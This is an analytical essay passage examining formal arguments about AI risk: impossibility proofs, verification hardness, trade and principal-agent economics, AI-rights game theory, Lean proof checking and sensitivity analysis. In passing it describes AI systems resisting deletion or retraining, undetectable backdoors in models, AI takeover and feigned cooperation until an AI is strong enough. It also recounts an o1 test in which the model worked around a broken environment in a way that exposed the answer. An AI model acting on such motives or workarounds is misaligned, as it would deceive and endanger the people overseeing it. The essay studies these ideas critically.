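B wins clearly. But adding up the ratings requires somebody to decide that Ann's 9 means the same as Ben's 9. Ann can also cheat by claiming to rate B at 0, which cuts B's total to 10 and makes her favourite win.

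*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops this approach for a setting in which each person's rating is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights that vary between people. Maximising total welfare then becomes a linear optimisation problem, which established methods can solve efficiently. Real preferences may not have this structure. But the result shows how much depends on the conditions, because a problem with no perfect solution for arbitrary rankings has an efficient one when preferences do.

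### Can training find a target with no volume?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes a more sweeping claim than Mishra or Alfonseca and colleagues do. Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility" and describes each as enough by itself to show that alignment is impossible, but later denies that the results are "a declaration of impossibility". One pillar is that safe systems have *measure zero*.

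Measure is a general word for length, area or volume. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. A neural network with a million parameters is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Yao claims that, for a common type of network, the safe ones have zero volume in that space.

The proof fails because it relies on two assumptions that can't both be true. It counts a network as safe if the network's safety margin is at least ε. It assumes that this margin changes continuously with the parameters, but also that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push a safe network below ε. Someone who must stay at least 2 metres from a cliff edge and is standing 3 metres away cannot break the rule by moving a centimetre. Similarly, if a network's margin is above ε, so are the margins of all networks close enough to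 it, and together these networks occupy a positive volume of parameter space.

Yao also argues that if perfectly safe systems have measure zero, then so do systems that may be unsafe on some fraction ε of inputs, for every ε above zero. If we set ε to 1, this would mean that the set of all systems has measure zero. The proof treats the systems that meet a looser standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. Yao's own simulation is also evidence against this claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. If such policies had measure zero, we would expect to find none.

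Even a repaired proof wouldn't show that training cannot find a safe system. Suppose a program converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by the formula *F* = *aC* + *b*, and training has to find *a* and *b*. The only values that are right at every temperature are *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 32. That pair is a single point in a plane, so it has measure zero, and a program that picked *a* and *b* at random would never hit it.

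Now train the program on two readings, 30.2 °F at −1 °C and 33.8 °F at 1 °C. Half the sum of the squared errors works out at

(*a* − 1.8)² + (*b* − 32)²

Start with both numbers at zero and use *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a suitable step size, each step halves the remaining distance:

| Steps | *a* | *b* |
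|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.744 | 31 |
| 10 | 1.798 | 31.97 |
| 20 | 1.799998 | 31.99997 |

After 20 steps, the difference is too small for any thermometer to detect. If we double the step size, training reaches the exact answer in one step. Yao calculates that finding the safe set by sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 tries, but that estimate applies to random guesses, and training moves toward its target, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl even though the bottom is a single point.

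Yao also has a theorem that a training path will almost never meet a set this thin. Yao assumes as an axiom that training paths avoid thin sets, and justifies this by saying that a typical path does. A path chosen without regard to the target would miss it, but gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the error.

The temperature example works because the error is smallest at the right answer. Nobody knows how to define an error that is smallest exactly when a powerful AI system is safe, so the example is no evidence that alignment is easy. But it does show that the volume of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to reach. For the same reason, a theorem that *dangerous* systems have measure zero wouldn't show that AI is safe, since training might still lead to them.

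### Hard to check in the worst case

Yao's argument about checking whether a system is safe starts from sounder mathematics. A *tautology* is a logical formula that is true whatever its variables stand for, such as "*p* or not *p*". A formula with *m* variables has 2ᵐ cases. One false case shows that it isn't a tautology, but nobody has a fast method that confirms every tautology. Problems in which a counterexample is easy to check form the class *coNP*. Recognising tautologies is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

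Yao turns any Boolean formula into an AI system that reads one bit for each variable, behaves safely if those bits make the formula true, and behaves unsafely otherwise. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast method for verifying the safety of every AI system would therefore give a fast method for recognising tautologies, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

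If a formula fails in only one case, the system is unsafe on one input in 2ᵐ. The theorem therefore covers only people who insist on an error rate below that. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion from powerful AI, and says this falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, greater complexity takes it out of the region:

| Bits of input | Error rates the theorem covers |
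|---|---|
| 20 | below 1 in a million |
| 30 | below 1 in a billion |
| 100 | below 1 in 10³⁰ |

Someone who can recognise a failure, and can accept one in a billion inputs failing, may simply test the system. If the true failure rate were higher, 4.6 billion random inputs would reveal at least one failure 99% of the time.

Yao points out that random testing is weak against an AI system with the wrong goal, which may search for exactly the rare situations that testers miss. Good average performance is therefore little comfort when one failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that a system is safe on every input. But the hardness theorem shows only that any fast verification method will fail on some systems, and developers can choose to build others. Checking that software never crashes is also at least as hard, in the worst case, as recognising tautologies,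 yet Claude proved that 123 libraries never crash.

Large neural networks might still be hard to verify in the typical case. Reluplex, a 2017 method for proving properties of neural networks, has worked on specific, bounded problems, which is far short of verifying the safety of a modern language model. Neither that gap nor the worst-case theorem shows whether a better method exists.

The worst case does matter if somebody deliberately builds a system that is hard to check. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger based on cryptography, but the trigger goes off on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. Random tests would almost never find a trigger that responds only to a long secret password. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in certain machine-learning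 models so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could find it. An inspector who distrusts the developer therefore can't rely on examining the finished model.

### Limits on universal guarantees

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an impossibility result more constructively. It builds on Scott Aaronson's work on how much people must communicate to reach agreement. In Nayebi's model, people and AI systems exchange messages until they approximately agree on every item in a list of objectives. He proves that in the worst case the amount of communication must grow with the number of objectives and participants, however intelligent the participants are. If the list contained everything that anybody values, they could never exchange enough messages to agree on all of it.

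The proof identifies the quantities that cause the trouble, so it suggests what to change. People can settle on a short list of the objectives that matter most to them. Nayebi gives procedures that reach agreement under stated conditions, and shows that limited sampling will miss rare, harmful situations. That is a reason to concentrate oversight on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading it evenly. The procedures work only if the participants follow them, so they offer little protection against a system that lies about what it has learned. A reader can see this limitation in the assumptions and ask whether it applies to a particular system.

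The sound theorems are most useful against promises that cover every case. If a company advertises a scanner that can correctly classify any AI system as safe or harmful, Rice's theorem shows that the scanner will sometimes be wrong or give no answer. If a developer claims that its method of combining feedback is fair however people disagree, Arrow's theorem is a reason to ask which of the theorem's fairness conditions the method violates. A dangerous system could also pass every test in a finite set, because some inputs would remain untried.

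A regulator can respond by making the developer prove that a system has the required property. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it is usually much faster. The regulator could refuse any system without a proof, as the cautious gatekeeper does, but it would then also refuse safe systems that nobody managed to prove safe.

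## Do theorems about trade and contracts show that humans would be safe?

Some people think we don't need a proof that a powerful AI is safe, because the AI would gain more from trading with us than from getting rid of us. They usually rely on *comparative advantage*, a theory the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

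### Trading with somebody who is better at everything

Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or do one repair. The AI gives up 10 programs for every repair it does, while the person gives up only one. Both are therefore better off if the person does repairs for the AI in exchange for more than one but fewer than 10 programs per repair.

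Say the AI runs for 10 hours a day and needs 20 repairs, and a group of people have 20 hours of work to offer. If they do the repairs for five programs each, the day ends like this:

| | The AI has | The people have |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 800 programs, 20 repairs | 20 programs |
| With trade | 900 programs, 20 repairs | 100 programs |

The derivation is sound, but "better off" here means only better off than without trade. Someone who does eight repairs a day can earn at most 80 programs, because the AI would do the repairs itself if each one cost more than 10 programs. That is enough to live on if food and shelter cost 30 programs a day, but if they cost 100, the person starves despite gaining from trade.

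The cost of living could rise that far if somebody can make more AIs. Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead hold enough solar panels to run another AI for an hour a day, and the AI produces 100 programs in that hour. If the machines are cheap, somebody will pay nearly 100 programs for the land, and a person who earns 80 can't match that. If the number of AIs is fixed, the land can't be used this way and stays cheap.

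In the theorem, each party also has only two choices, to trade or to do without, but a stronger party may be able to take what it wants. Trade with these people brings the AI an extra 100 programs a day. If their land would bring it 500, the AI gains more by seizing the land, unless it would lose more than the difference in the fight.

### Would scarce computing power protect human jobs?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at all of them. His argument depends on a shortage of *compute*, the computing power that AI needs and people don't. In his example, one unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the doctor's next-best use of that time is worth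 $50, the two produce $1,050 when the AI sees the patient, and $2,200 when the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. The doctor therefore keeps the job despite being worse at it.

Smith said this outcome was possible but not guaranteed. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost their work to motor vehicles because the city land and human labour they required became more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy, and Smith allowed that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He expected governments to prevent this. He also thought the rising cost of chip factories might limit compute before energy did.

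When Smith reposted the article in 2026, he said most readers had thought he was promising jobs, and he put his condition first. The argument works if something limits AI but not people, such as a legal cap on the land and energy that data centres may use. In that case the protection comes mostly from the cap, and comparative advantage explains why people would still have work.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a more ambitious claim, made by some optimists, that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large, or would sell people some sunlight. He points out that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he would hardly miss it, and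 he would not pay $77 for a biscuit if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic and works through an example with hot dogs and buns. But he objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

He is right about the theorem. But to conclude that an AI would take Earth's sunlight, he also needs to assume that it would not care about people, would seek all the energy it could get, and could take the sunlight with little effort. To support the idea that AI will be relentless, he describes a test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a way to start it with a command that also revealed the answer. This is some evidence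 that training on hard problems produces persistence, but a system can persist at a puzzle without seeking all the energy it could get.

### Wages when AI can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, offers a formal model of wages in such an economy. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing energy. Other work, perhaps including live theatre, is *supplementary*. He proves that AI will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

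*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace everybody's work, and *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output. Each worker earns the value of the compute they save. Take 100 workers, each of whom one unit could replace, and set *A* at $50 a day:

| Units of compute | Output per day | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
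| 900 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1% |

Every worker still earns $50 a day, but the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

Restrepo explains that if AI left some bottleneck work entirely to people, as readers of Ricardo might expect, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, which would hold the economy back. In the earlier example, a large enough population of AIs would have to do some of its own repairs. A repair would then trade for 10 programs, which is the highest price people could ever get.

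Restrepo's model partly supports Smith, who told critics that no amount of compute could make human work worthless, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for compute. Wages in the model do stay above zero, but extra compute lowers the value of each unit towards *A* instead of raising it without limit. In a version where AI also does scientific research, the formulas imply that production workers' wages keep rising with technology, though more slowly than output.

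Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so a competitive market must already pay them at least that much. Individuals can still lose, and some workers' wages may drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

This proof requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own these resources. Even so, a tenant who owns no land could be worse off. The answer also holds only while people keep what they own, which is built into the model because everyone in it buys and sells in competitive markets.

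Others have described the paper less carefully. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated. He wrote that much of today's work *may* never be automated, and his model does not show how much of it is supplementary. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that one might read the paper as a formal version of the idea that a vastly superior AI would keep people around because its own time is valuable. But compute in the model is a resource like steel, with no aims, and no AI decides whether to keep people around.

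### Hiring an agent cleverer than yourself

Economists do have models of workers with their own aims. In these models, a *principal* hires an *agent* who has different interests and knows things that the principal doesn't. Suppose the owner of a shop hires a manager. The shop has an 80% chance of making $100 if he works hard and a 40% chance if he doesn't, but he dislikes working hard as much as losing $10. The owner can see the takings but not his effort, so she offers him a bonus for success. The bonus must be at least $25 to make hard work worthwhile for him, because working hard raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of $25 is $10. With a $25 bonus, he earns $20 on average, which is $10 more than he needs to make up for the effort. That extra $10 is an *agency rent*, which he would not get if she could watch him work.

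In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that chase easily measured targets or seek influence, until people lose control. Hanson understood this to mean that better AI would extract such large rents, and fail its principals so badly, that people would end up far worse off. He knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economists had found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide their actions or coordinate easily, but had not found that smarter agents are harder to manage. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in those models are still modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

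Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, consulted economists who work on these models and concluded that the models settle very little. The models assume that agents are perfectly rational, and usually that principals are too. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have therefore hardly studied the situation of Hanson's young monarch, so their failure to find a danger there is weak evidence that none exists.

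Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The shop owner can't tell whether her manager is working, but she knows that working and shirking are his only options. Many people who worry about AI fear an action that nobody thought of. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to make the oceans less acidic succeeds through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model that leaves out such actions rules out this danger by assumption. If economists add such an action, the disaster follows almost directly from the new assumption, so Carlier and Davidson expected to learn little from adding it. A commenter fairly objected that supply and demand is also a simple model and is still useful. But even a useful model of unforeseen actions would not show how likely they are.

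Most of the models also assume that courts can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would stop using AI if they could not enforce contracts with it. This reply is reassuring only if people notice the problem in time and can still stop.

Even in ordinary cases, the results depend heavily on details. If the shop owner can charge the manager $10 for the job, and the manager doesn't mind the risk, he will still work hard for the $25 bonus but will earn no rent. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents "will" get some rents, but changed the word to "could" after a reader pointed to a model in which agents get none.

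Christiano said that his scenario does not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could save ordinary ones and use the resulting influence later. For example, an agent might spend his earnings on a gun and shoot the principal, and no calculation of agency rents would include that loss. This answers Hanson's objection, but it is not evidence that the scenario will happen.

Carlier and Davidson still thought new models could help estimate how much AI systems might earn. Rents could rise if AI becomes harder to monitor, or fall if companies can copy AI systems cheaply and make them compete. Other researchers use the framework mainly to describe the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares aligning an AI to writing a contract that can't cover every situation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*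 (2026) applies the framework to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from an alarming model and look for a way out of it. They treat humanity and AI as two players, each of whom can attack the other, meaning try to disempower it permanently, or ignore it. The AI's payoff comes first:

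| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they do. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein think present law encourages this dilemma because a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, so an AI with its own goals has good reason to expect an attack.

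They first consider giving AI a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right forces people who exploit an obedient AI to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. If the 5,000 in the table were 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and no right of this kind could end it. People might also take the right away later.

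Salib and Goldstein favour letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But they could make billions of small trades that benefit both sides, and an attack would end them. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 5,000, and trade adds 100 a year for ever. If both sides value each year 99% as much as the one before, trade adds 10,000 in total, so peace is worth 13,000 and is better than attacking. If they value it only 90% as much, trade adds 1,000, so peace is worth 4,000 and attacking is still better.

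Even with the larger gain, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein say that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. To do that, the rights would have to change the payoffs when somebody attacks, as well as the payoffs of peace. Salib and Goldstein also say that an AI with property has something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it from lesser crimes.

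They openly assume that an attack can be profitable, that striking is safer than waiting to be struck, and that a war destroys more than a one-sided attack. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. *From Conflict to Coexistence* (2025), a draft posted on a forum in response to an earlier version of their article, uses different payoffs. If AI and people already depend on each other moderately, the AI gets 4,000 for attacking peaceful people and 3,500 for peace, so it attacks, and people who expect this also attack. If they depend on each other heavily, the AI gets 3,000 for attacking and 4,000 for peace, and peace can last as long as each side trusts the other. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so the models show which comparisons matter but not how they will turn out.

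Salib and Goldstein limit their case to moderately powerful AI systems, which would run a real risk by fighting people. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from us, though they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time. Their case therefore has the same gaps as Ricardo's theorem. An AI that can copy itself and run the copies on land it has seized would lose much less when trade ends. An AI might also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win a fight.

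### The same faults as the alarming arguments

These arguments mostly fail in translation and application, as the power-seeking theorems do. People read "gains from trade" as "safe" and "agents earn modest rents" as "agents will not take over". The trade theorem also assumes that nobody can take by force what they could buy, and those who fear that AI will take over dispute this assumption. Anyone who cites the theorem against them without defending the assumption is using it as a chameleon model.

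Trade could still reduce the danger. Enforceable contracts and useful human work could raise what an AI expects to gain by cooperating, and the more it expects to gain, the surer of success it must be before a takeover is worth attempting. To find out how much trade would help, researchers would have to study what particular systems want, what people can offer them, and whether anyone could stop them from just taking it.

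## Which safeguards carry over from economics?

Few of the disputes over trade, voting or power-seeking were mainly about a faulty derivation. Exceptions include Lucas's algebra and Yao's proof about safe networks, and computers can now catch many such errors. On application, economists have spent four decades working out how to tell whether a conclusion depends on doubtful assumptions, but they have paid less attention to translation.

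### What a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code in Lean that a computer can check, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not.

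A Lean proof with a sign error would normally fail the check. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about formal mathematics, warns readers to check first whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. By Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean also allows zero, and that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

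Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon come to light. A definition that is too weak is more dangerous, because it makes a theorem easier to prove:

```
def Safe (system : String) : Prop := system = system
theorem every_AI_is_safe (system : String) : Safe system := rfl
```

The first line defines a system as safe if it is identical to itself. The second proves that every AI is safe, and the proof is correct. The checker treats `Safe` as a label and would accept the same proof if the label were `Dangerous`.

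In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tests automated proof checking with seven tiny files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated check, including one run by a separately written checker. Only a person who read the definitions could catch them.

In serious mathematics, that can take a lot of reading. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong version of such a hard theorem would probably be false. That is no help with `Safe`. Xena also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem.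 (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

A proof checker will also accept whatever follows from contradictory assumptions. Someone who entered Yao's two incompatible assumptions about safety margins as axioms could prove both that alignment is impossible and that it is easy. Authors can guard against this by giving one small example that satisfies all their assumptions at once, such as the robot in the corridor for the power-seeking theorem.

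The checker itself may have bugs. After AI agents helped find some in August 2026, Lean's creator added four more checkers (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Mathematicians used it that November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its developer recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026). Such checks no longer require a specialist. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow, and AI risk theorists could follow them too.

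### When proofs are cheap

Romer feared a market for lemons, in which readers give up on theory because checking it wastes too much of their time. Computers can now do part of the checking, but AI also makes theorems much easier to produce. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

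If a reader needs two hours to check a paper's derivation and three to check its words and assumptions, ten papers take 50 hours. If computers then check the derivations but the number of papers rises to a hundred, the reader needs 300 hours.

When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also easier to choose assumptions for the sake of a conclusion. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and most of them don't appear among the results. Leaving problems out does little harm in pure mathematics, where a correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, and where other people had usually stated the problem years before. Someone writing about AI risk chooses the assumptions as well as the conclusion. They could do what Pfleiderer called theoretical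 cherry-picking in an afternoon, by asking a model for a hundred sets of assumptions that imply that AI will seize power, or that it never will, and publishing the most respectable set.

Specialists in formal proof already see a gap between proving a theorem and explaining it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of OpenAI's formal proofs diverge from the accompanying prose, and that most of the prose is impenetrable. The Lean proof leaves them little doubt that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, even though the version in ordinary language is mostly incomprehensible. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true may accept that. But a correct theorem about AI risk is of little use to people who can't follow it well enough to compare its assumptions with a real system.

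Proofs that are easy to produce will therefore probably make it harder to tell good AI risk theory from bad, at least until readers stop treating a proof as a sign of care. AI could also help with the other 300 hours, but an AI reviewer would need to know what people want from safety to judge whether a definition of "safe" is adequate, and no proof checker can confirm that judgement.

### Saying what a theorem covers

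A statement in Lean has to list every condition that the theorem needs. If Judd had written his theorem on capital taxes in Lean, the statement would have included the condition that the economy and the multiplier converge, and a reader might have asked sooner whether they do.

Authors can do much the same in ordinary language. A plain version of the theorem on optimal actions might read: "An agent must choose between two branches, one of which offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards, the larger branch is best at least as often as the smaller one." The author would then list the conditions: there are finitely many states, the agent acts optimally, the copy is exact, and the agent can't reach either branch in any other way. Finally, the author would add that the theorem doesn't show which rewards training produces or whether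 anybody comes to harm on the larger branch.

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. Put this plainly, the result is clearly weaker than the paper's title, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained". Reassuring arguments also need their claims and conditions stated plainly, as Noah Smith did when he reposted his article on jobs with its main condition at the top.

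Another test is to change the names. In a 1976 essay, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then credited the program with understanding. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. If we replace "power" in the theorems with "average achievable value", they say that optimal agents often move to states with more average achievable value. That is still interesting, but its connection to controlling people now clearly needs explaining. Likewise, "both sides gain from trade" becomes "each side ends up with more than it would have had alone", which can be true even if one side starves.

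The modeller can also merge states that the agent would hardly distinguish, or split one state into several, and then recalculate the share of goals that favour staying on. Thorstad's Dreamland is a test of this kind. Such a test takes minutes for small models. If the share changes a lot, the modeller should publish the different results and defend one description of the states as the closest to how the agent would see its choices.

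These tests take little effort, but there is little direct evidence that they change what readers conclude. Turner and colleagues stated their cautions plainly, and people still cited the paper as proving more than it did. Researchers could test for an effect with an experiment like Eriksson's. Some readers would get the usual abstract, others would get a plain statement of the result and its conditions, and all would say which claims about real AI systems follow.

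### Varying the assumptions

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously". Economists typically tried many versions of an equation and published the one they liked. Leamer took data on executions and murders in American states and imagined several analysts who disagreed about which other causes of murder belonged in the equation. Some could only conclude that executions deter murder, while others could conclude either that they do or that they don't. He called any inference about deterrence from these data "too fragile to be believed".

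Leamer's remedy was *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst tries a range of assumptions and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. He wrote in 1985 that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the range of conclusions is "narrow enough to be useful".

The test can be too strict. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a version of it to the causes of economic growth and found that almost every published result was fragile. Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this was bound to happen, because with enough equations at least one will give an odd answer. He ran about two million equations and looked at where most of the estimates lay. By that standard, 22 of 59 possible causes seemed to matter. Whoever runs the test has to decide which assumptions are reasonable enough to include, which takes the kind of background knowledge that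 Pfleiderer's filter relies on.

In 2020 Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature*, prompted by the use of models in the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked modellers to vary all their uncertain assumptions together, avoid complexity for its own sake, be open about whose interests and values shaped the model, remember that quantification can do harm, and admit what they don't know. The first request makes a big difference to the range around Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%. Changing the probability of one of his six premises at a time by ten percentage points gives answers between 3.9% and 6.4%, while changing all six together gives answers between 1.6% and 12.7%. Varying the premises one by one would therefore make the estimate look much more robust than it is.

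Manski's method of adding assumptions in layers, weakest first, works for counting arguments too. The patient robot in the corridor goes through the door in four of the six orderings of its rewards. How likely it is to do so depends on what we assume about training:

| Assumption about training | Chance that the robot goes through the door |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| No ordering is more than ten times as likely as another | 17% to 95% |
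| No ordering is more than twice as likely as another | 50% to 80% |
| All six orderings are equally likely | 67% |

The 50% comes from making each of the two orderings that favour the switch twice as likely as each of the four that favour the door. A reader can stop at the last row whose assumption they believe. A writer who reports only the 67% relies on the strongest assumption in the table, while someone who replies that counting goals shows nothing at all accepts only the weakest. Evidence about training could justify a row in between.

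Theorists can also change a model's assumptions and see whether its conclusion still holds, which philosophers call *robustness analysis*. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended it in 2010, using models of why industries cluster in one region. Paul Krugman's original model assumed, for convenience, that part of every shipment melts in transit like an iceberg. Later models replaced this and other convenient assumptions, and industries still clustered. That is a reason to think the result comes from the economic mechanism the models share rather than from the assumptions that were replaced.

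Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that such models are rarely independent, because they usually share some assumptions that nobody has replaced. If one of those assumptions is false, all the models can be wrong. Agreement between them may suggest a cause worth looking for, but it can't confirm that the cause operates in the world.

Both sides have a point about the power-seeking theorems. Turner and Tadepalli's result does not need optimal agents, so optimality was a simplifying assumption, like iceberg transport costs in trade models. But their paper, the original one, and Krakovna and Kramar's paper on trained agents all shuffle rewards among a list of states. The three theorems share this method, so their agreement provides much less support than three independent results would. The most informative new theorem would drop the shuffling and derive the distribution of goals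 from some account of training.

### Did any of this improve economics?

Economics has become much more empirical since Leamer's complaint. Daniel Hamermesh found that theory without simulations fell from about 58% of the articles in three leading journals in 1983 to 19% in 2011. Joshua Angrist, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used machine learning to classify economics papers published since 1980, and found that even traditionally theoretical fields had become more empirical and that economists had come to cite empirical papers more than theoretical ones.

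In 2010 Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that economists had better answers as well as more data. They thought sensitivity analysis had helped, but that the main cause was better research design, meaning experiments and natural events that make two groups comparable, such as a lottery for school places. Leamer replied that a well-designed study shows what happened in one setting, and that people still need assumptions to apply the result to another.

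In 2015 Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce the main results of 67 economics papers. Without help from the authors, they succeeded with only 22. Journals later tightened their rules on sharing data and code. When Abel Brodeur and a large group of colleagues checked 110 recent papers from economics and political science journals with such rules, they could reproduce more than 85% of the results. The two samples are too different for a direct before-and-after comparison, but the gap is large. Brodeur's group also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, and only about 70% of the results held up under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Publishing the code seems to have helped most with ensuring that the data and code produce the published numbers, which is the empirical counterpart of derivation.

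None of this shows that economists now write better theory. Lucas and Moll published their two limits in 2014, three decades after Leamer's article and well into the shift towards data. Economists mostly came to rely less on models, rather than learning to tell sound ones from unsound ones. This suggests that in AI safety, experiments on real systems may settle more questions than changing how people write theorems, which is a different lesson from the one Romer had in mind.

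### No past cases, and little time

Economists could turn to data because they have thousands of schools, firms and tax changes to compare. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that permanently disempowered humanity and others that tried and failed. A run of good outcomes is also limited evidence that the risk is low. If a company has launched twelve models without a catastrophe, and we treat the launches as independent and equally risky, we can rule out (with 95% confidence) only a risk above 22% per launch. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 safe launches. But the launches aren't equally risky, because each new model can usually do more than the last.

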